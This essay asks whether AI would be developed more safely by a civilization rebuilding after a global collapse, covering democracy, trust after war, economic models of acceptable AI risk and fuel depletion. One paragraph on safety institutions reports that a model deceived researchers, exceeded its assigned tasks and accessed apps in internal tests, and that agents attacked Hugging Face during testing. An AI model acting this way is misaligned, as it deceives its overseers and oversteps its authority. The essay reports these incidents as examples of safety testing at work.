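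The arithmetic supports that conclusion but makes it less comforting. Four in 74 is about 5 percent. If each of 36 independent societies had that chance of becoming somewhat democratic, the chance that at least one did would be 86 percent. But if one of the 36 came to dominate the world, and democracy gave it no advantage, the chance that it was somewhat democratic would still be only about 5 percent.

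As OscarD says, the count is weak evidence. Its result depends on how Claude chose and divided the civilizations and on what counts as democratic, although OscarD checked the borderline cases. Almost all of the civilizations were also agricultural. Democracy might have appeared with industry even if Athens had never existed, because factory workers in cities can organise and strike. In that case, the count would be a poor guide to whether a society advanced enough to build AI would be democratic.

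OscarD also notes a problem with judging from our own history. People in a world without democracies probably wouldn't ask how common democracy would be if history were rerun, so the fact that we are asking may be evidence that our world is unusually democratic, though OscarD isn't sure the argument works.

In a comment on OscarD's post, Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, accepts for the sake of argument that democracy and good values would eventually recover. Before they did, the world might be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian state, which could make itself permanent. Or people might build advanced AI while their values were temporarily worse, and the AI could then lock in those values.

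This objection is serious because it makes the answer depend on timing. Suppose a rebuilt society is authoritarian for its first 250 years and a flourishing democracy afterwards. OscarD's optimism is justified if the society develops superintelligence in year 300, but if inherited methods let it do so in year 200, the democracy may never arrive. A society that recovers technology faster than institutions is therefore in more danger than one that recovers both slowly, even if its values are improving.

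### What war and disaster do to trust

Studies of war survivors offer some evidence on whether catastrophes make people more or less cooperative. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Michal Bauer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. It found that people exposed to more wartime violence tended afterwards to join more local groups, take a greater part in community affairs and behave more generously in experiments. In northern Uganda, for example, Christopher Blattman compared young men whom rebels had abducted with similar men who had not been abducted. The former abductees were about a quarter more likely to vote and about twice as likely to be community leaders.

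These results support OscarD's view that looters may do well in the first weeks but cooperative communities will survive better over the years. But Bauer and colleagues found some signs that war mainly strengthens people's loyalty to their own group. In one of the studies, people in Georgia and Sierra Leone divided money between themselves and a partner. Those who had suffered more from war shared more equally with partners from their own group, but not with outsiders. The effect was strongest in people who had been children or young adults during the fighting.

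The worst pattern for AI might be a country whose citizens trust each other and hate foreigners. It could organise a huge AI project very efficiently and would be reluctant to accept limits on it. Tomasik raised a similar possibility in response to the argument that survivors must learn to cooperate in order to rebuild. Survivors might stop fighting among themselves because of authoritarian rule or strong group loyalty, without coming to care more about outsiders.

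Later research is less encouraging even about trust within a society. Pierluigi Conzo and Francesco Salustri found in *A War Is Forever* (2019) that Europeans exposed to the Second World War in their first six years were less trusting and less socially active decades later. Charlotte Fiedler reviewed the newer literature in 2023 and concluded that armed conflict mostly harms the bonds within societies, and that the damage to trust is especially clear. War might make people both more active in their communities and more suspicious, since someone who expects betrayal has good reason to join a strong local group.

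Pandemics may have a similar effect. In *Epidemics and Trust*, Arnstein Aassve and colleagues (2021) used an American survey to compare trust among descendants of immigrants from countries with different death rates from the 1918 influenza. For each additional death per thousand people in the ancestors' country, the share of descendants who said most people could be trusted was about 1.4 percentage points lower. This suggests that parents passed their distrust on to children who had not lived through the pandemic. Countries differ in many other ways, though, so the influenza may not explain the whole difference.

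Natural disasters sometimes have the opposite effect. Alessandra Cassar and colleagues ran experiments in rural Thailand several years after the 2004 tsunami and found that people from villages it had hit were more trusting than people from other villages. Perhaps they remembered that neighbours and strangers had come to help.

None of these disasters came close to a global collapse. The tsunami killed a small fraction of Thailand's people, and aid arrived from all over the world. The influenza killed at most about one person in twenty, so it is weak evidence about a catastrophe that kills nine in ten. The studies also measure effects within one or two lifetimes, so they are most relevant to recoveries that take a few decades. Still, they make it doubtful that suffering alone would make people more willing to trust distant rivals, as an agreement on AI would require.

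### What people would have to rebuild

The world has some institutions for governing AI, most of them only a few years old, and a collapse would end nearly all of them. Leading companies test models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. Outside groups such as METR and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests. Courts can hear claims against developers, journalists report on developers' mistakes, and OpenAI's nonprofit board has a safety committee.

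OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows what such institutions can do. The company had planned to release the model in October, with major improvements in carrying out tasks without human help. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

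To make that decision, OpenAI needed tests that could detect the problem, results from an earlier model for comparison, and a safety team whose judgement could delay a valuable product. Waiting was also easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two related models the week before, so customers already had something good to use. The first company in a rebuilt world to make a powerful model would have no earlier product to sell while it waited, and perhaps no earlier model to compare it with.

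Survivors could copy AI safety tests from a document, but the willingness to act on the results would be harder to recover. That willingness depends on employees who would complain if managers ignored the results, customers and courts that would punish a harmful release, and managers who expect to be in business next year. A rebuilt society would need time to redevelop these conditions because an archive can't preserve them.

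The case also shows how limited present institutions are. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results. Cancelling a release does not stop a company from using the model internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, before any customer was involved. Present institutions are useful, but they have not made AI safe, so a rebuilt civilization without them would lose only a partial safeguard.

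### A clean slate

Some existing institutions may be worse than nothing, because the people who benefit from them prevent anyone from building better ones. One commenter on MacAskill's draft argued that survivors could see which earlier institutions had worked and rebuild without the incentives that keep the bad ones in place. The commenter gave this as one reason why leaving the outcome to chance again might not be so bad.

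MacAskill complains in the Forethought essay that most democracies still have each voter choose a single candidate, although researchers have known of much better methods for decades. People in power resist changing the rules because that would change who holds power. A rebuilt country could adopt a better method at its first election. Similarly, it could put AI companies under public control, or make them pay for the risks they imposed, before any of them were rich enough to resist.

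People who have seen institutions fail sometimes build better ones. The people who wrote West Germany's 1949 constitution had watched the Weimar Republic fail, partly because its parliament could bring down governments without agreeing on new ones. They required parliament to elect a new chancellor to remove the old one, and the country has been stable ever since. But they worked under the protection of foreign armies and soon had American money to rebuild with. After the First World War, people in central and eastern Europe also wrote hopeful new constitutions when their empires collapsed, with much less help. By early 1938 most of those countries were dictatorships. Survivors of a global collapse would have no outside protectors, so their situation seems closer to the second case.

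Even if the collapse removed today's vested interests, new ones would soon form among the people who controlled food, fuel and weapons, and these people would write the rules.

Putz's reason for hope is that people in a rebuilt civilization would know from the start what AI could become. In our civilization, companies built powerful AI before most politicians took the possibility seriously, and governments have been trying to catch up. A rebuilt government could write safety rules before its first advanced chip factory opened, train inspectors while models were still weak, and begin negotiating with other countries decades before anyone had a lead to protect.

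This advantage requires only that people know their predecessors built such machines. It doesn't depend on fear of AI or on memory of how the collapse happened, so it could last longer than the caution that follows a disaster. It also addresses one of the worst features of the first run, when many rules came after the products they were meant to control.

But a rebuilt government that knew superintelligence might decide who ruled the world would have a reason to make AI a secret military project from the beginning. For most of AI's early history, governments treated it as one research field among many, and scientists in rival countries published their methods openly. The United States imposed similar secrecy on atomic energy once it understood its importance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the technology under civilian control but made most of the knowledge secret, even from Britain, which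 had helped to build the bomb and decided within six months to build its own.

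## Would a poorer society accept more risk from AI?

Even a well-governed society has to decide how much danger to accept for AI's benefits, and its decision may depend on how poor its people are. People who are cold and hungry have less to lose than people who live well, and more to gain from machines that could make everyone rich. A rebuilt civilization that was still poor when it developed advanced AI might therefore take risks that today's rich countries would refuse, even if it shared their values and understood the danger equally well.

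Economists describe this with utility, a number for how good a person's life is. Utility rises with consumption, the goods and services a person uses, but each addition raises it less than the last. An extra $1,000 a year might let a poor family eat properly, while a rich family would barely notice it. Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, observes in a set of slides that we don't need a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone. Rich people have more use for extra years to enjoy what they already own. So as a society gets richer, it values safety more relative to further consumption.

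### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner chooses how long to run it to maximize expected utility. Death counts as zero utility, so Jones needs an estimate of the value of being alive. What Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000.

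Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk. In this case, g/δ is ten. A year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start and more as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until that value reaches ten and then switches it off.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent.

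If the annual risk were 2 percent, the limit would be five instead of ten, and the planner would never start. But Jones notes that people with little would be more willing to gamble. Under the same rule, with γ at 1, a society five times poorer would run this more dangerous AI for about six years, at a total risk of 11 percent, and then stop while still much poorer than Americans are now.

### A single gamble

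A one-off choice makes the effect of poverty easier to see. Suppose AI would immediately multiply a society's consumption, c, by ten, but had a probability d of killing everyone. If u is utility, the society should accept when

(1 − d) × u(10c) > u(c),

so the highest risk it would accept is 1 − u(c)/u(10c).

In this example, the rich society has a consumption of 1 and a utility of 6, to match Jones's estimate. If u = 6 + ln c, where γ is 1, a tenfold increase in consumption raises its utility from 6 to 8.3. The highest risk it would accept is then 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28 percent. The table compares this result with those for a society five times poorer and for the curve u = 7 − 1/c, where γ is 2.

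| Utility function | Society | Utility now | Utility after success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | Rich (c = 1) | 6.0 | 8.3 | 28% |
| 6 + ln c | Poor (c = 0.2) | 4.4 | 6.7 | 34% |
| 7 − 1/c | Rich (c = 1) | 6.0 | 6.9 | 13% |
| 7 − 1/c | Poor (c = 0.2) | 2.0 | 6.5 | 69% |

With the logarithmic curve, multiplying consumption by ten adds 2.3 to anyone's utility, so the poor society accepts more risk only because it has less to lose. The other curve caps utility at 7. The rich society is already at 6, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 14 percent. The poor society would risk losing 2 points for a chance to gain another 4.5.

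The 69 percent is hard to believe, though. Jones mentions that a year of life can hardly be worth less than a year's consumption, since anyone would give up their consumption to have it. Yet on this curve, a year of life in the poor society is worth only 0.4 years of consumption. At a seventh of American consumption, less than $6,000 a year, utility would be zero and people would lose nothing by dying. Billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living.

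A curve between the two, with γ at 1.5, avoids the first problem and gives acceptable risks of 19 percent for the rich society and 46 percent for the poor one. Even this difference may be too large. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman compared countries outside the United States in 2017 and estimated that the amount people will pay to avoid a given risk of death rises roughly in proportion to their income. That fits the logarithmic curve better than the other two.

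These limits are the highest risks a society would accept, which may differ greatly from the risk it faces. If the true risk were 5 percent, both societies would go ahead on any of these curves, and if it were 80 percent, both would refuse. Poverty changes the decision only if the risk lies between the two societies' limits. The range between the limits is narrow on the logarithmic curve and wide on the others.

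*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines what incentives a misaligned superintelligence would have to help or harm people, whereas Jones assumes it would harm them. If it often had reason to leave people alone, d would be lower for rich and poor societies alike.

### Buying safety

A society can also spend money to make AI safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a planner who makes this choice continually as technology improves. The level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. The planner lets them consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. The annual risk of existential catastrophe is

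δ = kA^α x^β,

where k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the risk, and consuming a smaller share of output lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than both α and 1. This means that a society can always reduce the risk by keeping consumption steady and spending all its new wealth on safety, but that each further sacrifice achieves less.

At first, people are poor and the planner spends nothing on safety, so the risk grows along with technology. Once people are rich enough to value a little more safety over a little more consumption, the planner gives up a growing share of output for safety. If γ is greater than 1, the risk falls fast enough for civilization to have a chance of surviving forever. If γ is 1 or less, people still value extra consumption too much, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and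 fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and the world has been on the rising part of the curve since about 1949. The annual risk is now 0.1 percent and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. They also consider a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The annual risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century, and enough repeats would presumably make catastrophe inevitable. Based on the simulation's numbers, repeating the years since 1949 would carry a risk of about 4 percent. That estimate assumes a current risk of 0.1 percent a year, far below what Christiano fears from AI alone.

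A poor society would also buy less safety for a given danger. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an American, more than a year's output per person. A risk of that size spread over two decades could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it. On the curve with γ at 1.5, a year of life in a society five times poorer is worth about a quarter as many years of consumption. By the same reasoning, that society would spend little more than 1 percent of its much smaller output a year.

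Such a society might still be wise to grow quickly. In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stagnation is not safe once any dangerous technology exists. Growth can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people willing to pay for safety sooner.

### Could a poor society have advanced AI?

The main objection is that a society able to build advanced AI from nothing would already be rich. It would need chip factories, large power stations and many educated people, and an economy that could support these would probably give its people a standard of living similar to ours. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build this into their model, where A stands for both technology and potential consumption, so a society can't be both poor and technologically advanced.

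A poor society could have advanced AI if it inherited models from before the collapse. The clearest case is a pandemic that kills most people but leaves the data centres intact. Consumption might fall to a fifth of its old level within a year or two, while the surviving chips and weights would work as well as before. If no models survived, people would have to become rich before they could build their own, and the argument from poverty would be much weaker.

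Even in the pandemic case, a model that people had already been using safely would not become much more dangerous because its users were poor. Poverty would affect what they did next, such as training it further without tests or letting it run the power grid because the engineers had died. AI might also raise their consumption more than tenfold. If it could raise it 50-fold, to the level that the rich society would reach, the acceptable risk on the logarithmic curve would be 47 percent instead of 34.

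A large country can afford an expensive weapon while most of its people are poor. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, three years after a famine that killed tens of millions. It had received Soviet help, and it knew from others' work that a bomb was possible. A rebuilt country that still had the AI methods from before the collapse might put a large share of its resources into one project, although making advanced chips requires many more specialised industries than making a bomb.

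### Who takes the gamble

Jones's planner cares equally about everyone, but in practice a few governments and companies would make the decision. They might be rich even in a poor society, or they might care more about winning than about consumption. Jones suggests in the slides that entrepreneurs may not be very averse to risk, which would put them nearer the logarithmic curve than other people are.

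Competition can make developers take risks that none of them would choose alone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. With enough competitors, the companies keep racing even when they expect human-level AI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

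In this model, the effect of wealth depends on the number of competitors. Giving each competitor more resources reduces the risk from the AI they build when there are few of them, because they can put more into safety as well as speed, but increases the risk when there are many. A poor world might therefore be more dangerous than a rich one if each had two developers, but safer if each had twenty.

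Carl Shulman made a related objection in a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's first version of the growth model. He argued that countries that fear conquest may spend heavily on dangerous technology however well their people live. The current AI race supports his objection. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Under ordinary investment theory, they should wait when so much is uncertain. Tan attributes their haste to each side's wish to reach advanced AI first.

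Rich countries have spent far less on safety than these models recommend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, about a millionth of its output. They think this leaves out a great deal, including the cost of regulation, and spending on AI safety has grown since. But in most of the cases Jones examined, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk alone would be justified, even for people who cared nothing about future generations. The models describe what a sensible planner would do, but a rebuilt society might not act that way even if it became rich.

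### What else people could hope for

Advanced AI might also save lives, and this affects how much risk is acceptable more than extra wealth does. In a second model, Jones compares ordinary growth of 2 percent a year with AI that brings growth of 10 percent but carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent, but it rises to 29 percent if AI also halves the ordinary death rate. It rises because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does, and because dying of cancer is as bad for an individual as dying because of AI.

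*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), takes this much further. If people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence could give them 1,400, launching it would raise their life expectancy unless the risk of extinction was above 97 percent. If it could give them only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 50 percent in a society whose people had only 30 years left. Sickness, like poverty, could therefore make a gamble on AI more attractive. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for hurrying abhorrent in present circumstances.

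But a rebuilding society could also lengthen lives without superintelligence, using the vaccines, antibiotics and clean water supplies described in its old books. Bostrom notes that people who could foresee a large fall in ordinary death rates might do better to wait, perhaps for decades, while AI became safer. Houlden's extension of Jones's model adds the option of waiting, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

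Survivors could also expect to get richer without AI, by copying what their ancestors had done. In Jones's second model, this lowers the risk they would accept. With γ at 1.5, a rich society growing at 2 percent a year would accept a risk of up to about 10 percent, while a society five times poorer with the same growth would accept about 25 percent. If the poor society could instead grow at 6 percent until it caught up, and at 2 percent after that, its limit would be about 12 percent. Poverty would therefore be most dangerous in a society that could run powerful AI but had little prospect of ordinary growth, perhaps because it was short of energy.

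## How would depleted fuels and ores change the pace?

A rebuilt society might well be short of energy, because people have already burned much of the fuel that was easiest to reach. The first industrial countries had coal close to the surface, oil that a simple drill could find, and metal ores much richer than many of those that remain. Without such accessible resources, a second industrialization would probably be slower, which would delay advanced AI.

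It is hard to know which of these resources were essential, because industry arose independently only once. The history blog *Collections* (2022) describes coal, steam engines and textiles as central to that industrial revolution, but that doesn't prove that every such revolution needs coal.

### What the first industrialization used

People in England burned coal for heat long before they used it for power. According to *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, makers of bricks, glass, nails and lime for mortar were burning large amounts of it by the end of the seventeenth century. Iron smelters switched later because they needed coke, a purified form of coal that people had first made for drying malt. Campop (2025), a group of population historians at Cambridge, describes the switch to coal as many local changes at different speeds, with nearly every place using a mixture of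 fuels.

Coal won out because it was abundant, not because it was cheap. The Victorian Web notes that it took a century to compete on price with water power in factories, but that its supply was almost unlimited. Mill owners ran out of good river sites in the Pennine hills, and ironmasters could hardly find enough charcoal in a largely deforested Britain. A second industrialization could therefore start with water and wood, as the first partly did, but without coal it would eventually meet the same limits.

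For now, there is plenty of coal. The world has about a trillion tonnes of proved reserves, meaning known deposits that companies can mine profitably, and people burn about 9 billion tonnes a year. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse, notes that a single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain did in 1850.

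The comparison is a little too encouraging. The mine is in Wyoming, where workers dig the coal with enormous mechanical shovels and trucks and send it away by rail. Before railways, moving coal overland was prohibitively expensive, according to The Victorian Web, and Wyoming is a long way from any seaport. Survivors would know where to find coal, but many would live nowhere near it. The United States, Russia, Australia, China and India have about three-quarters of the world's reserves. Australia looks especially promising because it would probably be among the places least affected by a nuclear winter, and it has some of the world's best iron ore.

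Oil would be harder to get. Edwin Drake struck it 21 metres down in Pennsylvania in 1859, but companies now often drill through kilometres of rock, sometimes under the sea. Dartnell told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that survivors would struggle to obtain much, though they might find some in refinery tanks. They would also miss it as a raw material. Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?* quotes Dartnell as saying that many of the chemicals in pesticides and plastics come from crude oil. Chip factories need such chemicals too, but probably in small enough quantities for chemists to make them from coal or wood.

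Some ores have become much poorer. Around 1900, miners commonly dug ore that was 2 to 4 percent copper. The average today is about 0.6 percent, so miners must dig and crush several times as much rock for each tonne of copper. Iron is less of a problem, because miners in Australia and Brazil still dig ore that is around 60 percent iron.

### Heat without coal

In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell (2015) considered the harder case of survivors with no fossil fuels. His answer, which appears in Long Now's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

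Dartnell worries mainly about how a rebuilding society would produce heat. In an extract from the essay, *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), he imagines a society that connects generators to windmills and waterwheels, later builds dams, and runs electric trains instead of steam ones. It would still need very high temperatures to make iron, cement, brick and glass. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight enough to raise steam but can't easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace, so Dartnell concludes that people would have to burn something.

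Solar panels wouldn't help much at first. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that they need extremely pure silicon, which takes much the same technology to produce as computer chips. A society would need plenty of energy before it could make them. Old panels would supply some power for a while, but *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) reports Dartnell's estimate that their output falls by about 1 percent a year. At that rate, a panel would still produce 37 percent of its original power after a century if its glass hadn't broken and its wiring hadn't corroded.

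The best substitute for coal is charcoal, which people make by heating wood with little air. Brazil already uses it on an industrial scale. Lall describes how growers there plant fast-growing eucalyptus, and ironworks burn charcoal made from it in blast furnaces to turn ore into pig iron. So charcoal can support a large iron industry, but Brazil's foresters have diesel trucks, and its ironworks can buy machines from the rest of the industrial world.

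Wood also takes up a lot of land. *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), another extract from Dartnell's essay, considers coppicing, in which foresters cut trees such as willow and let them regrow from the stump. A hectare of coppice provides as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. To replace the 50 million tons of coal that Britain mined in 1850, people would have needed 5 to 10 million hectares, about a fifth to two-fifths of the island. They would also have needed that land for food.

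A collapse that killed most people would ease this land shortage because the survivors would need less food. Crops now cover about 1.6 billion hectares. If nine-tenths of the world's people died and the survivors planted a tenth of that land with coppice, the wood could theoretically supply as much energy each year as 0.8 to 1.6 billion tonnes of coal, roughly what the world mined annually in the early twentieth century. But much of the land would be too dry for such yields or too far from anyone who wanted the wood. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, but warns that as the population recovered, people would run short of land again, as the Elizabethans did.

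He therefore thinks that industry without coal would have to begin in unusually favourable places, such as parts of Scandinavia or Canada with large forests and fast rivers. Such places could also use electricity for some of the heat. Around 1910, Swedish engineers smelted iron ore in furnaces that used electricity to heat the ore and charcoal only to remove its oxygen, which took much less charcoal than an ordinary blast furnace.

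### What survivors would have instead

People have used up a lot of fuel, but most of the iron they have mined is still above ground. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that survivors could smelt the remains of a skyscraper after a thousand years, because even badly corroded steel is very rich ore. The world has roughly four tonnes of steel in use per person, so if 99 percent of people died, there would be about 400 tonnes for each survivor. Melting good scrap takes much less energy than smelting ore, and an electric furnace running on hydroelectric power can do it.

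Surviving machines would save time too. A precise metal screw is essential for making accurate machines, and according to Rodriguez the first one took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. Survivors could take one from a workshop and use it to cut more. She also describes a machinist in the 1980s who built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal.

Complicated products are much harder to make. Long Now describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, and the toaster worked for thirty seconds. An advanced chip would be far harder to make than a toaster.

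Knowledge would help most where the first inventors had wasted fuel. The earliest practical steam engines turned less than 1 percent of the heat in their coal into work, so they were useful mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Good steam engines in 1900 were about 15 percent efficient, and people who could build one from an old design would not need the early kind. Dartnell wonders whether a society could make the later machines without practising on the earlier ones. It might have to build some inefficient engines as training, but a few workshops could do that with charcoal.

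### Leaving coal in the ground

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that people should stop burning coal partly so that survivors of a future collapse could use it. Coal is the one fossil fuel that a society with simple tools could still mine in large quantities. If the present civilization burns all the accessible coal and then collapses, its successors may be unable to industrialise. MacAskill has suggested that donors could buy a coal mine and leave the coal in the ground.

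Dartnell told Rodriguez that this argument depended on the circumstances. Plenty of accessible coal remains today, and his essay was meant for a collapse one or two centuries from now, or for survivors who live far from a coalfield. Leaving coal in the ground would therefore matter little if an AI race led to a nuclear war in the next few years. It would matter much more if civilization lasted another century before collapsing, especially since mining companies tend to take the easiest coal first.

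Burning coal could also make farming harder. *Our Hunter Gatherer future* (2019) attributes the rise of farming to the unusually warm and stable climate of the past 12,000 years. When Rodriguez published her draft, more than two years after writing most of it, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because of extreme climate change. Temperatures might stay high for hundreds of thousands of years, and if that made farming very difficult, leftover coal would be little use.

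### How long recovery might take

The best-known estimates start from a collapse so severe that survivors lose farming as well as industry. Rodriguez assumes they could farm again within a few years, given a suitable climate, and then asks how long industry would take. Her main starting figure is 10,000 years, roughly how long it took in our history. She also considers 90,000 years, in case our Industrial Revolution came early by luck. On that figure, only one history in ten would have industrialised as soon as ours did.

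Rodriguez then estimates how much faster or slower things would go the second time:

| What is different the second time | Effect on speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources and surviving equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

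These factors multiply to make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. Dividing 10,000 years by that range gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years gives her pessimistic guess of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Depleted resources make little difference in this calculation. At worst, resources and equipment together double the time. Most of the optimism comes from surviving institutions and values, a factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that advantage, her best guess would become about 1,100 to 18,000 years. The studies of war and trust give reason to doubt that good institutions would survive so reliably, especially among people who had gone back to hunting.

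Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, supposes that only about a hundred people survive in one place. He thinks that once they could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did, they should return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Early farming populations doubled about every thousand years, so 20,000 years would allow twenty doublings, enough to turn a hundred people into about a hundred million. Industrial growth would then be much faster.

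Hanson thinks depletion would probably matter little, because growth rates don't seem to depend much on natural resources. Tomasik replies in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that growth might require some minimum of resources, since it is impossible with none. This is a good objection, because although Japan grew rich after 1945 while importing almost all its oil and iron ore, a whole planet can't import what it lacks.

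Jehn estimates that recovery might take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The total consists of about 2,000 years to get from hunting to established farming, 2,500 more to reach a complex society that could industrialise, and another 500 to become like the richest countries today. Jehn is fairly hopeful about the first two stages if the climate stays suitable, but much less sure about the last, partly because people have used up so much accessible coal and metal.

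If survivors kept farming, they would need only the last of Jehn's stages. With good books, they might complete it in less than 500 years. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 percent in 50 years by using technology from countries that had already industrialised. Survivors would have much of the same knowledge but no foreign companies to sell them machines. Recovery in one to three centuries therefore seems quite possible if they had coal nearby and reasonably good government.

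### Electricity for a second run

Slow growth in energy supply could delay AI. Suppose a recovering society generates 1 gigawatt of electricity on average and wants a data centre that uses 1 gigawatt. If it is willing to give the data centre only 1 percent of its electricity, it must first expand its supply to 100 gigawatts, a little less than Japan uses now. At an annual growth rate g, this takes ln 100 / ln(1 + g) years. A society willing to give 10 percent would need only 10 gigawatts, which takes half as long.

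| Growth in electricity supply | Years to reach 10 gigawatts | Years to reach 100 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 34 | 68 |
| 3% a year | 78 | 156 |
| 1.5% a year | 155 | 309 |

The United States went from about 1 to 100 gigawatts in roughly sixty years, between the early 1900s and about 1960, with plenty of coal and oil. Nobody knows what growth rate a society without them could keep up.

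A data centre of this size would match the largest ones today. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, the largest in September, has about 946 megawatts. These figures exclude cooling, which could add about a fifth. Microsoft is building a data centre in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

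A society could train useful models with far less than 1 gigawatt of electricity. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 770 chip-years to train, and each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Training it would therefore take about one megawatt for a year, or perhaps eleven megawatts if experiments took ten times as much computation as the final run. A society with 1 gigawatt could easily supply that if it had the chips. A shortage of electricity would therefore limit attempts to go far beyond today's AI more than attempts to repeat it.

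Running an inherited model takes even less power. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 6 kilowatts. When the wind was blowing, such a windmill could power a server with four modern chips, which uses about 4 kilowatts and could run a model like V4-Flash. In the first decades after a collapse, people with working chips could therefore use powerful old models, even if building a new gigawatt data centre took centuries.

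Once those chips had failed, people would need coal, charcoal or hydropower to rebuild the mines, steelworks and chemical plants that a chip industry depends on. But a society that could purify silicon for chips could also make solar panels, so its energy shortage might be ending by the time it was ready to train its own models. In that case, depletion would cause most of its delay in the middle of the recovery, long before anyone could build advanced AI.

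### Would a slower recovery be safer?

Beckstead writes in the GiveWell essay that some people have told him a catastrophe might leave humanity better prepared for dangerous technology, because it might set industry back further than science and society. People would then be more mature when they developed AI than we are at the same technological stage. Depletion could have this effect, because a lack of coal slows factories much more than it slows philosophy, law or mathematics.

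Beckstead's main reply was that it is hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead. Mindermann answered that people and institutions could improve in the meantime. He suggested that, at best, the world might gain a few hundred years in which society progressed as much as it has over the past few hundred, though he called this fairly optimistic. Beckstead also thought in 2015 that civilization was likely to be reasonably well prepared if nothing disrupted it, so a major catastrophe could increase the risks more than it could reduce them. Christiano's warnings about the present course make Beckstead's expectation look weaker now.

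Beckstead's objection that a catastrophe may delay social progress as much as technical progress applies better to the collapse itself than to depletion. If two societies collapse in the same way and one has less coal, its schools and courts might recover more slowly because they cost money, but they need not. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik says that delay may allow more time to reflect on AI, but that faster technology can also bring wisdom sooner, make it easier to monitor what others are developing, and make people less hostile to each other and rich enough to think about such questions. He considers the overall effect very unclear.

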